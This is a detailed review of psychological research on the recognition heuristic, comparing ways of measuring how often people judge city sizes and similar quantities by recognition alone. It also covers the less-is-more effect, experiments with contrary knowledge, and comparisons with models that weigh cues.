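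The formula can also be used to estimate r from adherence. With these validities, the Chicago students' 90% adherence implies an r of about .74, or .80 if their further knowledge was worthless (b = .5). Correcting for the confound therefore lowers the figure but still leaves a good deal of recognition use, provided the model is right about how people judge when they don't use the heuristic. The discrimination index can't show how often students with worthless further knowledge use the heuristic. They can't tell when recognition is misleading them, so the index is zero whatever r is.

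Researchers can also check whether the model fits. Its three trees have eight possible outcomes, five of which can vary freely once the number of pairs of each kind is fixed. The model has only four probabilities to account for those five, so it can fail to fit. According to Hilbig, it fitted very well in a first set of eight experiments with 400 participants. Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl also told some participants to use the recognition heuristic, and r was substantially higher for these participants than for those not given this instruction. This is good evidence that r rises when people rely more on recognition, but weaker evidence that r counts only judgements in which people ignore everything else. Someone who always thinks about what they know, and always finds that it favours the recognised city, will also have an r of 1.

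### Most judgements, but not every judgement

Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl applied the model to several data sets and, as Pachur and colleagues report, estimated that people judged by recognition alone on 62% to 76% of the relevant pairs (r = .62 to .76). Pachur and colleagues, who include Gigerenzer and Goldstein, take this to mean that people mostly use recognition in a noncompensatory way. Hilbig and colleagues concluded from the same work that "information integration beyond recognition plays a vital role". The estimates are compatible with both descriptions, but judgments on the remaining pairs didn't necessarily involve integration, because people may have guessed or relied on a different single cue.

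The discrimination index at first seems to give a much lower figure. Pohl reports that, by this measure, most participants did not use the heuristic. Pachur notes that most participants scored above zero on the index even when their adherence rates were rather high. Pachur and colleagues also cite d′ values between .34 and 1.1, well above the zero that the heuristic predicts.

The index identifies people who always judge by recognition alone, so these results don't show how often everyone else does. A person who consults further knowledge on three pairs in ten would fail the test, with an index of .12 given the validities in the table. Most judgements could therefore rest on recognition alone even if most people are not pure users. In *Recognition-based judgments and decisions*, an editorial by researchers from opposing sides of the debate, Marewski, Pohl and Vitouch (2011) sum up the newer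 measures as showing substantial use, though much less than adherence rates imply.

An r of .7 for a whole group could arise in two very different ways. Everyone might use the heuristic on 70% of the pairs, or 70% of people might use it always and the others never. If people divided so neatly, only about 30% should have an index above zero. The finding that most do suggests that many people use recognition alone for some pairs and other knowledge for others. (Researchers have since extended the r-model to ask whether r is higher for names that people know more about.)

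This inference depends on measuring the index accurately for each person, which is difficult. Suppose someone recognises 10 of 20 cities. There are then 100 pairs in which they recognise exactly one city, and suppose recognition points to the wrong answer in 20 of them. An index of .12 would have a standard error of about .10, because one side of the comparison is based on only 20 choices. Many people who sometimes use further knowledge will therefore be indistinguishable from people who never do, and some people who rely only on recognition but make slips will appear to have used further knowledge.

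### How well do the measures recover the truth?

Hilbig tested the measures on simulated people whose strategies he knew. Each person judged all 190 pairs of 20 objects, using recognition and one further cue. Users of the heuristic always chose the recognised object. Non-users chose it if they knew that the further cue favoured it, and otherwise chose the unrecognised object. Hilbig created eleven groups of 1,000 people, with between 1% and 99% users, and repeated the exercise under four conditions. The table gives the average distance between each measure's estimates and the true values, so .30 means an average error of 30 percentage points.

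| Simulated condition | Adherence rate | d′ | Discrimination index | r-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slips, a = .75, b = .65 | .30 | .49 | .01 | .02 |
| Slips on about 10% of choices | .29 | .32 | .18 | .05 |
| Slips, a = .90, b = .55 | .30 | .34 | .27 | .05 |
| Slips, further cue correlated with recognition | .33 | .34 | .19 | .08 |

The adherence rate greatly overestimated use of the heuristic throughout. The r-model was the most accurate measure when the simulated people made errors, as real people do. Hilbig helped to develop both the r-model and the discrimination index, and his simulated non-users behaved much as the r-model assumes. But the adherence rate's failure doesn't depend on how he simulated non-users, because the formula above predicts the same upward bias.

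The poor results for d′ may partly reflect how Hilbig used it. In the condition without slips, he counted only people with a d′ of exactly zero as users. But a pure user chooses the recognised object every time, and the z-score of 100% is infinite. Researchers commonly avoid this by adding half a choice to each count. With 75 pairs where recognition is right and 25 where it is wrong, this adjustment gives a pure user a d′ of about .4. If Hilbig made a similar adjustment, that would explain why his d′ detected almost no users even under ideal conditions.

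The discrimination index had a similar problem when Hilbig added slips. He then counted anyone with an index between −.05 and .05 as a user. With around 100 relevant pairs and slips on 10% of them, chance alone will put about half of the pure users outside that range. When recognition is more valid, it is wrong on fewer pairs, which makes the index less reliable. Conclusions about how many individuals are "true users" should therefore carry less weight than estimates of r for a whole group.

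The last condition is probably the closest to real life, because people who have heard of a city tend to know things in its favour. In this condition, the r-model overestimated use by as much as .18 when few people were users. Even an error of that size would only reduce the lowest published estimate from .62 to .44. But Hilbig set the correlation himself, and nobody knows how strong it is among people judging real cities. If it is stronger than in his simulation, the published estimates could be further off.

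Hilbig also applied the measures to real choices, using the experiment in which Glöckner and Bröder showed participants three further cues about American cities. Because the cue values were known, he could compare the measures with the strategy classification method, which assigned up to 36% of participants to noncompensatory strategies such as the recognition heuristic. The average adherence rate was 71%. When people with d′ near zero were counted as users of the heuristic, the share of users was 6%; when those with a discrimination index near zero were counted, it was 59%. The r-model gave an estimate of .40 for r, which was the closest to the classification result and required no information about the cues.

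Both methods considered only which city people chose, so their agreement is limited evidence of how people made those choices. When Glöckner and Bröder also considered response times and confidence ratings, they classified at most 7.5% of participants as users of the recognition heuristic, as Pohl reports. The r-model may therefore identify choices that look like recognition use without showing how people made them. However, proponents would not expect much recognition use in this experiment, because participants were shown information about the cities, including those they had never heard of.

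### Is a better measure enough without a better model?

Pachur accepts that the newer measures are an important advance over adherence rates and recommends them for studying how recognition use differs between people and situations, but he objects to using them alone to reject the heuristic. Besides arguing that exact measures will reveal errors in any model, he points out that precise models are easier to refute than vague ones. The availability heuristic, on which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, is harder to refute because it is specified much less exactly. Discarding the recognition heuristic for small errors would therefore penalise its developers for making it testable.

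Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl concluded that any theory of such judgements must allow for people using knowledge beyond recognition. In response, Pachur cites the comparison in which no compensatory model predicted people's choices better than the recognition heuristic did. He thinks the heuristic is still the best available model, and that a model is also valuable for the new experiments and predictions it suggests.

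Hilbig had answered part of this a year earlier. He concedes that the measures unfortunately don't identify what people do when they depart from the heuristic, but he also sees this as an advantage, because the results don't depend on which rival strategies a researcher includes. Pohl, writing in the same journal issue as Pachur, describes the r-model as a measurement tool that estimates how often people use the heuristic and isn't meant to explain why.

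Hilbig and Pohl have the better case on frequency. The heuristic could predict choices better than every rival and still describe only two thirds of people's judgements, and comparing models would not reveal that. Studying when people rely on recognition, which interests Pachur, also requires a measure like r. If people use the heuristic on 60% of pairs in every topic and have a knowledge validity of .7, their adherence rate will still rise from 82% to 86% as recognition validity goes from .6 to .9. A researcher could mistake that rise for a sign that people adapt their use of the heuristic to the topic.

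Pachur is right, though, that we can't tell from the estimates alone what should replace the heuristic. The r-model is also less neutral than Hilbig suggests. It assumes that further knowledge is as accurate when people recognise one city as when they recognise both, although people who recognise only one know nothing about the other. The remaining disagreement is partly about what to do with the heuristic, and less about whether anyone uses it. *On the role of recognition in consumer choice* describes a consensus that it explains some people's behaviour in certain circumstances.

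### Do people who recognise less judge better?

The less-is-more effect offers a more indirect test. If people use recognition whenever they can, those who recognise fewer objects should sometimes be more accurate. Goldstein and Gigerenzer give a formula for the expected share of correct answers when a person recognises n of N objects and faces every possible pair:

f(n) = 2 × (n/N) × (N − n)/(N − 1) × α + (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × ½ + (n/N) × (n − 1)/(N − 1) × β

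The formula's three terms cover pairs with one recognised object, pairs with none and pairs with two. Each multiplies the share of such pairs by the chance of a right answer. In the earlier example of 100 cities, with α = .8 and β = .6, someone who recognised 50 got nearly 68% right and someone who recognised all 100 got 60%. Someone who recognised 60 would get the best score, 68.1%.

This calculation assumes that people use the heuristic at every opportunity. If they use it only with probability r, and otherwise rely on knowledge with a validity of β, their accuracy on pairs with one recognised city falls from α to rα + (1 − r)β. If r is .7, the best possible score is 65.2%, and the advantage over full recognition shrinks from about 8 percentage points to 5. If r is zero, people who recognise only some of the cities cannot expect to outscore someone who recognises them all. Under these assumptions,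 a clear less-is-more effect would be evidence that people use recognition.

For their best-known illustration, Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, and so did all of the Germans. But about half of the Germans recognised both cities, so they must have had some other reason for their answer. One question put to so few people also can't show much about how often such an effect occurs.

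In a study of football forecasts, 50 Turkish students predicted the results of 32 English cup matches almost as well as 54 British students did (63% correct against 66%). When one team was wholly unfamiliar and the other was not, the Turkish students chose the more familiar team in 627 of 662 cases.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested for the less-is-more effect in three ways. (They had published these experiments before, as an erratum to their paper notes, so the earlier reports aren't independent support.) In the simplest test, they gave 52 Chicago students 100 questions about the 22 largest American cities and 100 about the 22 largest German ones. The students got 71.1% right for the American cities and 71.4% for the German ones. Pohl notes that Goldstein and Gigerenzer called this difference of 0.3 percentage points a slight less-is-more effect without reporting a statistical test.

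The students did no better on American cities, which is remarkable, but the comparison isn't a clean test of the heuristic because the two tests differed in more than how many names the students recognised. Some questions about American cities require no inference. Goldstein and Gigerenzer calculate that someone who knew only the five largest in order, and guessed whenever neither city was among them, would score 71%. They argue that such knowledge hides the effect by raising the American scores.

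For the next experiment, 16 residents of Munich came to the laboratory once a week for four weeks and judged pairs of American cities. In the first week, they chose an unrecognised city over a recognised one 9.6% of the time. By the fourth week, after the repeated tests had made the unrecognised names familiar, they chose those cities 17.2% of the time. Their accuracy on the repeated questions fell from 74.8% to 71.3%, as the less-is-more effect predicts. The fall was only just significant (one-tailed p = .04, or about .09 two-tailed).

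The same participants also chose between cities they had encountered only in the experiment and cities that were new to them. They chose the familiar names 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They had probably learned little about these cities except their names, so this result is stronger evidence than the small loss of accuracy, and it shows that recognition can influence a choice without much help from other knowledge. It doesn't show how people weigh recognition when they know more, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein later excluded recognition acquired in an experiment from the heuristic's domain.

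Goldstein and Gigerenzer also rescored the answers of the first Chicago group as if the test had contained 29 cities, then 28, and so on down to two. The formula used only the names that students recognised and assumed that they guessed whenever they recognised both cities. It correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall in 26 of 28 cases. This adds little to the 90% adherence rate, because students who chose the recognised city nearly every time, but for other reasons, would have produced much the same rises and falls in accuracy.

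Evidence from other researchers is mixed. In one of Pohl's experiments, people recognised on average 6.6 of 11 Belgian cities, 9.5 of 11 Italian cities and all 11 German cities. Their accuracy rose with the number they recognised, the opposite of a less-is-more effect. Reimer and Katsikopoulos found effects of 2 to 8 percentage points when groups of people decided together, but according to Pohl they reported no significance tests and used a lax criterion. They counted an effect whenever any group that recognised fewer objects outscored a group that recognised more, which will sometimes happen by chance.

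Pohl makes the same complaint about the ice hockey study. Pachur and colleagues had cited it as an example of the effect because one participant who recognised about half the players got 86% right, while the one who recognised the most got 76%. Pairs of participants who show the reverse are easy to find in the same data. Pachur later analysed all the participants and did find that accuracy rose and then fell as recognition increased. But when he reviewed ten data sets in which recognition validity was higher than knowledge validity, he judged the evidence for the effect mixed.

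The less-is-more effect should often be small or absent even if people use the heuristic. Sometimes the validities don't favour it. Pohl calculated that the heuristic would predict no effect in four of his data sets and effects of 2.2 to 8.0 percentage points in four others. More importantly, people who have heard of more cities usually know more about them as well. In the example with 100 cities, the advantage of recognising only 50 disappears if the person who recognises all 100 has a knowledge validity of .68 instead of .60. Pachur found that the validities varied with the number of recognised objects in many data sets, and his simulations showed that this could greatly reduce the effect.

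The missing effect is evidence against the heuristic only if the heuristic predicted a sizeable effect for the particular people and objects in a study, which it often doesn't. Some critics, including Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl, have nonetheless counted it against the heuristic. Finding the effect wouldn't prove that people use the heuristic, either. Pachur and colleagues cite simulations by Michael Dougherty and others in which the effect appeared even though the simulated people judged by degrees of familiarity, without dividing names into recognised and unrecognised.

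## Does knowledge that speaks against the recognised object change the choice?

High adherence rates would be stronger evidence for the recognition heuristic if people kept choosing the recognised object when they knew something against it. Goldstein and Gigerenzer predicted in 2002 that they would, because people using the heuristic look up nothing beyond recognition. Pachur, Bröder and Marewski (2008) review early tests of this prediction in *The Recognition Heuristic in Memory-Based Inference*. In the first, Goldstein and Gigerenzer told American participants that German cities with a football team in the top league are larger than cities without one in about 78% of cases. Participants also learned which of several cities they recognised had a team, but nothing about cities they had never heard of. When later asked whether a recognised city without a team or an unfamiliar city was larger,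 they chose the recognised one 92% of the time.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer concluded that recognition alone had decided these choices. Their critics answered that a single cue less valid than recognition would not change the choice even if participants took it into account. The arithmetic supports the critics. If recognition has a validity of .80, as in the Chicago pilot study, and the football cue has a validity of .78, their weights (validity minus .5) are .30 and .28, so a person who adds up the cues will still choose the recognised city.

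The recognised city's lack of a team is even weaker evidence against it than these weights suggest. The 78% applies to pairs in which one city has a team and the other doesn't, but participants didn't know whether the unfamiliar city had one. Only 18 clubs play in the league, so the unfamiliar city probably had none either. Most later experiments have the same problem, because people can't recall anything in favour of a city they have never heard of.

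The psychologists Newell and Fernandez repeated the experiment in 2006 with 48 participants. One condition copied the original. In the other, they made it more probable that an unfamiliar city had a team, so that the lack of a team counted more strongly against a recognised city. Participants' choices agreed with recognition 72.6% of the time in the copy and 55.5% in the changed version. Someone who ignores the football information should not respond to this change. The 72.6% is also far below the original 92%, so the first result was less secure than it had looked.

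### Famous small towns

A harsher test uses places that people recognise and know to be small. Oppenheimer (2003), in *Not so fast! (and not so frugal!)*, asked 50 people at Stanford University to compare six nearby places, such as Sausalito and Milpitas, with invented cities such as Heingjing and Schretzburg. He counted only answers from people who recognised the local place and not the invented one, which left 81 of a possible 300. People judged the local place to be larger in only 37% of those answers.

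In a second experiment, 172 students judged places that are famous for something other than their size, including Chernobyl, Timbuktu and Nantucket (known from a limerick). In the 410 usable answers, they chose the famous place slightly over 40% of the time. Both rates are significantly below chance, whereas people who judge by recognition alone should almost always choose the recognised place.

Defenders of the heuristic reply that many of these participants didn't need to infer anything. Pachur and colleagues distinguish cue knowledge from criterion knowledge, which is knowledge of the quantity itself. Knowing that a town has no airport is cue knowledge, and it leaves the town's population uncertain. Someone with criterion knowledge, who knows that Sausalito has only about 7,000 inhabitants and thinks of Chinese cities as large, can deduce that Heingjing is larger. Gigerenzer and Goldstein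 give the example of Bernard Madoff. People recognise him as a money manager but don't infer that he was reputable, because they know directly that he wasn't. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein call the heuristic noncompensatory, they mean that no other cue can overturn recognition, and they accept that direct knowledge of the answer can. They concede that they may have added to the confusion in 2002 by using "further information" and "further cue values" interchangeably.

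The distinction makes sense, but it doesn't fit everything Goldstein and Gigerenzer wrote in 2002. Pohl quotes a passage on objects that people recognise for having a small value, in which they wrote that "the recognition heuristic still predicts that a recognized object will be chosen". They had also limited the heuristic to quantities that people can't readily access, which is hard to reconcile with that passage. Oppenheimer was therefore testing a claim they had made.

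If researchers exclude people who know that a recognised town is small, they should also exclude people who know that a recognised city is large. Pohl points out that two of the 2002 experiments included the largest German or American cities, and that Goldstein and Gigerenzer removed the three largest only in a third experiment. Some of the choices they counted in the heuristic's favour may therefore have been deductions from that knowledge. Pohl had reported results against the heuristic in 2006. With Hilbig and Bröder, he later found that criterion knowledge plays some role, but that his main results remained when they controlled for it.

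Criterion knowledge explains less of Oppenheimer's second experiment, since few students are likely to know the population of Timbuktu. Beliefs about large foreign cities cannot explain all of it either, because he found the same result when both names seemed to come from the same country, as with Chernobyl and the invented Svatlanov. Gigerenzer and Goldstein object that his task differed from theirs. Their participants knew that the cities were real and which set the questions drew on. They add that nobody can calculate a recognition validity for a set that includes invented cities.

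This complaint about the materials is reasonable, but a student who rejected Chernobyl because they knew it only from the nuclear accident was using knowledge beyond recognition. Proponents later accounted for such cases by adding the evaluation stage. Oppenheimer had foreseen this defence and argued that if people must consider what they know about each city before deciding whether to rely on recognition, they are no longer judging by a single cue.

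### Recognition acquired in the laboratory

An experimenter can't control what people already know about real places. Ben Newell and David Shanks avoided this problem in 2004 by inventing companies for a hypothetical stock market. Participants saw some of the names repeatedly until they recognised them, and learned that recognition helped to predict which shares would do well. Before choosing between two companies, they could pay for advice from three experts. They bought advice 48% of the time, even when they had seen only one of the two names before. When the advice favoured the unfamiliar company, they chose that company almost 60% of the time.

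The purchases are unusually direct evidence of what people look up. Someone using the recognition heuristic has no reason to buy advice, so participants can't have been using it on trials where they bought some. When they bought none, they behaved as the heuristic predicts, though some may just have been saving money. Newell and Shanks also reminded participants that they knew the names only from the experiment, which may have made recognition seem less informative.

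In 2006 Bröder and Eichler ran a similar experiment. They repeatedly showed participants the names of little-known towns and had them memorise facts about these towns. Participants then judged from memory which of two towns was larger. When three facts counted against the familiar town, they chose it only 40% of the time. Recognition still had a large effect of its own, but it didn't determine the choice by itself.

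To interpret the 40%, we need to know how often people follow this kind of recognition when nothing counts against it. Basehore and Anderson (2016), in *The Simple Life*, had 30 students look at ten invented city names, such as Weingshe in China, and then choose between each city and a new invented one from the same country. Half the students saw one set of names first and half saw the other, so the sound of the names could not explain the overall result. When students recognised only one of the two names, they chose it 74% of the time, and 8 of the 30 always chose it.

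The students knew nothing else about the cities, so this is good evidence that recognition alone can sway a choice. Rates for real cities are often 90% or more, which also suggests that people trust recognition less when they have just acquired it in a laboratory. Part of the gap between those rates and Bröder and Eichler's 40% is therefore probably due to the artificial recognition, and the rest to the contrary facts. The comparison is rough because Basehore and Anderson's students saw each name only once before choosing.

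### The airport experiment

Richter and Späth's three experiments used names that participants recognised from everyday life. In the airline experiment, participants chose the recognised airline 98% of the time when all three facts they had learned about it were favourable. The rate fell to 88% with one unfavourable fact, 81% with two and 67% with three.

Pachur and colleagues considered the third experiment, about American cities, the best test yet carried out. Participants had to remember whether each recognised city had an international airport. People in a pilot study had rated this the most valid of six cues, with an average validity of .82. Participants chose the recognised city 82% of the time when it had no airport, 98% when it had one, and 95% when they had learned nothing about an airport there.

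Richter and Späth concluded that they had found no evidence for a noncompensatory use of recognition. This puzzled Gigerenzer and Goldstein, who asked for the individual data. In those data, 17 of the 28 participants almost always followed recognition even when the recognised city had no airport, while the other 11 were close to chance.

The averages show that some participants used what they had learned about airports, because the conditions differed in no other way, but they don't show how many did. If the 11 participants had chosen the recognised city about 95% of the time when they knew nothing about an airport, learning that it had no airport lowered their rate by almost 40 percentage points and hardly affected anyone else. The averages also don't show whether these 11 weighed the airport against recognition, since they may have guessed or decided by the airport alone.

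The individual data show that a missing airport was not enough to change most participants' choices. Gigerenzer and Goldstein go further, arguing that people who weighed the cues and gave the airport more weight than recognition should have chosen the recognised city about 0% of the time, which nobody did. This argument holds only if the airport is the stronger cue, which depends on the measure. Population correlated more strongly with having an airport (.71) than with being recognised (.56), but Hilbig and Richter put the validity of recognition at .88, higher than the airport's .82. With weights of .38 for recognition and .32 for the airport, a person who adds up the two cues chooses the recognised city every time. The 17 participants could have been doing this, particularly if they assumed that the unfamiliar city had no airport either.

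Rates near 50% are ambiguous too. A participant might know that one city without an airport is a state capital and know nothing else about another. If they chose the first city over unrecognised ones and rejected the second, they would follow recognition about half the time without ever guessing. Neither Richter and Späth's averages nor the individual rates can distinguish this participant from one who guesses whenever recognition and the airport cue conflict.

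### Three facts against the recognised city

Pachur and colleagues made the conflict stronger by using several facts at once that spoke against the recognised city. In each of three experiments, 40 students in Berlin judged the populations of British cities. The critical questions compared six cities that most Germans recognise, including Brighton, York and Sheffield, with ten that few recognise, such as Walsall and Swindon. Recognition validity was a little over .70. Brighton and York are smaller than most of the unfamiliar cities, so students who knew the true sizes would often have chosen the unfamiliar city.

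In the first two experiments, students memorised whether each recognised city had significant industry, an international airport and a team in the top football league. The researchers never mentioned that these facts might help them judge a city's size. In the first experiment, every recognised city had at least one of the three features. Students chose the recognised city 95.6% of the time, and the number of facts against that choice made no significant difference.

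This was less of a challenge than it sounds, because even students who added up the cues had no clear reason to reject Brighton or York. Both cities had industry but no airport and no team. Weighted by the students' own estimates of validity, recognition (.20) and industry (.25) add up to .45 in the cities' favour, and the lack of an airport (.32) and a team (.14) adds up to .46 against them.

In the second experiment, students learned that Brighton and York had no significant industry either. They chose these cities 86% of the time, down from 95.5%. The weights against the cities add up to .74 and recognition has a weight of only .22, so people who added up the cues in this way should almost always have rejected them, but most students didn't. However, the calculation exaggerates the conflict because an unfamiliar city may also lack all three features.

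Students may also have used the facts because an experimenter had just taught them and seemed to expect students to use them. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore taught nothing, and asked students what they knew about the three features only after they had made their choices. When students believed that a recognised city lacked all three, they still chose it 93% of the time, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's summary. The effect of further knowledge was about half as large as in the second experiment, but statistically significant. Teaching may have exaggerated the effect in the earlier experiments, or the third may have understated it because students relied on knowledge that the three questions didn't cover.

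Individuals differed greatly in all three experiments. Among students who had faced the hardest conflicts, 22 of 37 always chose the recognised city in the first experiment, 18 of 39 in the second and 15 of 33 in the third. Four students in the second experiment chose it only 10% to 29% of the time when they knew nothing in its favour, and two in the third never chose it. These six students followed contrary knowledge nearly every time, a pattern that Gigerenzer and Goldstein had looked for but not found among Richter and Späth's participants.

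Students who always chose the recognised city may have recalled nothing else about it, as the heuristic requires, or they may have recalled the other facts and given recognition more weight. Pachur and colleagues see little sign that students gave recognition more weight, because students rated the airport and industry as more valid than recognition. But they add that people may still trust recognition more because it is the only cue whose value they know for both cities. They conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also leave open whether people stop searching or decide by recognition after other facts have come to mind.

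People can also learn that recognition itself is misleading. In their second experiment, Basehore and Anderson gave 71 students feedback on ten pairs of real cities. The better-known city was larger in eight of the pairs for one group, five for another and two for the third. The students then judged ten new pairs without feedback, and the three groups chose the recognised city 95%, 92% and 83% of the time, respectively. Even in the third group, most choices still agreed with recognition, but the students may have had other reasons for them, since the new pairs included such famous cities as Athens and Buenos Aires.

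### What counts as a fair test?

Defenders of the heuristic discount many unfavourable results because the experiments did not meet all three of Gigerenzer and Goldstein's conditions (substantial recognition validity, cues recalled from memory and recognition acquired naturally). Pachur and colleagues had already listed eight ways in which experiments differed from the situation the heuristic describes. Some experimenters created the recognition themselves, taught the cue values, displayed them during the task, used artificial objects or gave information about the unrecognised object. In other experiments, recognition had low validity, participants had criterion knowledge, or it was unclear what kind of further knowledge they had.

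Other evidence supports several of these points. Pachur and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants relied less on recognition created in the laboratory when they knew its source than when they wrongly believed they had acquired it elsewhere. In Richter and Späth's experiment on animals, recognition is also a poor guide to population size, because people have heard of many endangered species. Participants who knew that a species was endangered also had something close to criterion knowledge, since they knew its population was very small.

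Pohl replies that Goldstein and Gigerenzer broke some of the conditions themselves. In a cue-learning experiment they published in 1999, participants could consult their notes while choosing, so they didn't have to remember anything. The experiment with Munich residents relied on recognition acquired in the laboratory. The football experiment also breaks a condition on the longer list, because the experimenters taught participants the cue values.

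Pohl also finds the eight points hard to satisfy together, since experimenters who don't teach the cue values can't be sure what participants know. Pachur and colleagues had raised this objection to Pohl's own experiments. In their third experiment, they tried to avoid this dilemma by asking students about three cues afterwards, but the students could still have used other knowledge.

The three conditions from 2011 are easier to apply. The table shows which experiments met them, and how often participants chose the recognised object in the circumstances least favourable to it. "Varied" means the researchers made recognition more valid in some experimental conditions than in others.

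| Experiment | Substantial recognition validity | Cues recalled from memory | Recognition acquired naturally | Chose the recognised object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small towns near Stanford | Unknown | Yes | Yes | 37% |
| Invented companies | Varied | No | No | About 40% |
| Little-known towns | Varied | Yes | No | 40% |
| German cities, second version of the football test | Yes | Yes | Yes | 56% |
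| Airlines | Unknown | Yes | Yes | 67% |
| American cities and airports | Yes | Yes | Yes | 82% |
| British cities, facts taught | Yes | Yes | Yes | 86% |
| British cities, own knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | 93% |

The conditions seem to matter. In all four experiments that met all three, participants chose the recognised object more than half the time, and in three of them they did so on more than 80% of trials. But the experiments also differed in how many facts went against recognition and how much these facts mattered, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the conditions. People also used contrary knowledge even when the conditions were met. Newell and Fernandez used real cities, natural recognition and recalled cues, and the rate of choosing the recognised city still fell to 56% when they made the lack of a football team more informative.

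### Comparisons with models that weigh the cues

Both sides accept that some people reject the recognised object when they know enough against it, but disagree about how to model those people. Gigerenzer and Goldstein rely on the model comparison that Gigerenzer ran with four colleagues, in which no compensatory model predicted people's judgements better than the recognition heuristic.

In one part of the contest, German voters predicted which of two candidates would win more votes in a state election. When they recognised only one candidate, they chose that candidate 87% of the time if nothing they knew about the party counted against the candidate, and 73% of the time if they believed the candidate came from a small party. In the rival model, a voter chooses the recognised candidate unless the candidate's party falls below a threshold size. Other rival models had thresholds for the number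 of unfavourable facts, or for how long a person takes to recognise a name.

In the later parts, the researchers estimated each person's threshold from half of the data and used it to predict the other half. The heuristic, which has no threshold to estimate, predicted the new judgements better than its rivals for nearly every participant. In a study where people ranked political parties, one rival fitted the existing rankings better than the heuristic for 13 of 26 participants, but predicted new rankings worse for all 26.

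The model comparison is weaker evidence about how people decide than these results suggest, because participants rarely chose against recognition. In the study of city sizes, they chose the recognised city 96% of the time when they knew something more about it. Each person made only about 20 such choices, so on average they chose the unrecognised city less than once. That is too few choices to estimate how much contrary knowledge a person needs before choosing the unrecognised city. A rival model with a badly estimated threshold will predict worse than the heuristic even if the person does weigh the cues.

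Glöckner and Bröder's comparison found the opposite, with parallel constraint satisfaction models fitting most participants best. One reason for the disagreement is that they showed participants the cue values, even for cities the participants had never heard of. An unfamiliar city could therefore have several known advantages, which are a much better reason to choose it than the familiar city's lack of an airport. In the contest that Gigerenzer and his colleagues ran, participants had to rely on memory and could recall no such advantages.

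The two groups also used different evidence. Gigerenzer and his colleagues scored the models on choices and rankings, whereas Glöckner and Bröder also considered response times and confidence. If researchers record only choices, someone who considers contrary facts but still chooses the recognised city will look like a user of the heuristic. That person may, however, take longer to choose and feel less confident than someone who does use it. This may be why classifying Glöckner and Bröder's participants by choices alone had suggested more use of the heuristic.

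Gigerenzer and Goldstein can fairly object that this experiment lies outside the heuristic's domain. But the display can't explain why researchers classified the same participants differently when they took response times and confidence into account. To find out whether people also weigh cues they have to recall, researchers would need to record these measures in a memory task, with contrary facts strong enough to change a good share of the choices.

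## What decides whether someone follows recognition on a given occasion?

People who follow recognition on one question often don't follow it on another. Gigerenzer and Goldstein explain this with two steps. A person first finds out whether they recognise one object and not the other, because they can use the recognition heuristic only if they do. In the second step, the evaluation stage, they decide whether it is reasonable to rely on recognition for this judgement.

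In 2002, Goldstein and Gigerenzer said only that the heuristic suits topics in which recognition validity is well above one half. They described the evaluation stage as a separate step in 2011, when answering critics who took them to mean that people follow recognition blindly. Adding this stage also let them explain experiments in which people rejected the recognised object, such as Oppenheimer's with famous small towns.

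Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe two signs that might warn people against relying on recognition. One is that the objects don't come from a definite set, as the 128 players in the men's singles at Wimbledon do, so nobody can say how valid recognition is. The other is that someone seems to have chosen the pair to mislead. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked audiences outside the United States whether Detroit or Milwaukee has more people, some people chose Milwaukee, which they had never heard of, because they suspected a trick question. Gigerenzer and Goldstein assume that without such signs, people rely on recognition by default as long as it is reasonably valid.

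### Do people rely on recognition more where it is more valid?

Rüdiger Pohl tested this in 2006 by asking two questions about the same Swiss cities. Recognition is a good guide to their populations (α = .86) but not to their distance from Interlaken, near the centre of the country (α = .51). Participants chose the recognised city 89% of the time when judging population and 54% of the time when judging distance. When α is close to .5, someone who never uses the heuristic will choose the recognised city about half the time, so 54% corresponds to an r of only about .08.

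In *Within-person adaptivity in frugal judgments from memory*, Filevich, Horn and Kühn (2017) review Pohl's experiment and two similar comparisons, one by Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl and the other by Pachur, Mata and Schooler.

| What participants judged | Recognition validity (α) | Estimated reliance on recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss cities: population | .86 | .66 |
| Swiss cities: distance from Interlaken | .51 | .08 |
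| Italian cities: population | .87 | .65 |
| Italian cities: height above sea level | .53 | .20 |
| American cities: population | .90 | .80 |
| Diseases: how common they are | .62 | .30 |

The first two comparisons are more convincing because they used the same names and changed only the question. The third compared diseases with cities, which differ in many ways besides the validity of recognition.

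Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked for the same pattern across the literature by plotting adherence rates against recognition validity for 43 experiments or experimental conditions. The correlation was .57, so differences in validity go with about a third of the variation in adherence. Part of the correlation is automatic, since adherence rises somewhat with validity even if people use the heuristic equally often everywhere. Also, in some of the 43, the experimenters created the recognition or displayed the cues, and adherence was mostly lower in these. For both reasons, Pohl's experiment is better evidence than the correlation.

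To adjust in this way, people need some idea of how valid recognition is. Filevich and colleagues had the same 99 Americans judge pairs of cities both for population and for distance from Dubai. The researchers distinguish two possibilities. People might sense how valid their own recognition is and follow it on a matching share of trials, or they might have only a rough idea of how useful recognition is for a whole subject, such as the size of cities.

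If the first possibility is right, people with a higher α should follow recognition more often than others judging the same subject. Pohl (2006) and Pachur and Hertwig (2006) both looked for this relation and found none. Gigerenzer and Goldstein point out that most participants in Pachur and Hertwig's study had an α between .55 and .65, which left too little variation to detect a relation easily. But people also estimate the validity of their own recognition poorly, so they would have trouble matching how often they follow it to how valid it is.

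Another of Pohl's experiments supports the second possibility. Famous mountains tend to be high, but he selected a set in which recognition was hardly better than chance as a guide to height. Participants still chose the recognised mountain at a high rate. Filevich and colleagues cite a later study by Pohl, Michalkiewicz, Erdfelder and Hilbig, which similarly found that people's use of recognition depended on its validity in the wider subject, not for the selected items.

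People therefore seem to adjust their use of recognition to the subject, without keeping track of how well it is working. But almost all of this evidence consists of group averages, and Filevich and colleagues warn that a minority of participants could change the average while the rest behave as before.

### Effort, time pressure and instructions to think

In *Think or blink*, Hilbig, Scholl and Pohl (2010) argued that people are more likely to use heuristics when they deliberate than when they judge intuitively. They reasoned that intuition combines many pieces of information with little effort, so an intuitive person gains little by ignoring some of them. Someone who deliberates has to work through the facts one by one, so a shortcut saves them effort. Many psychologists instead associate heuristics with quick, intuitive judgement.

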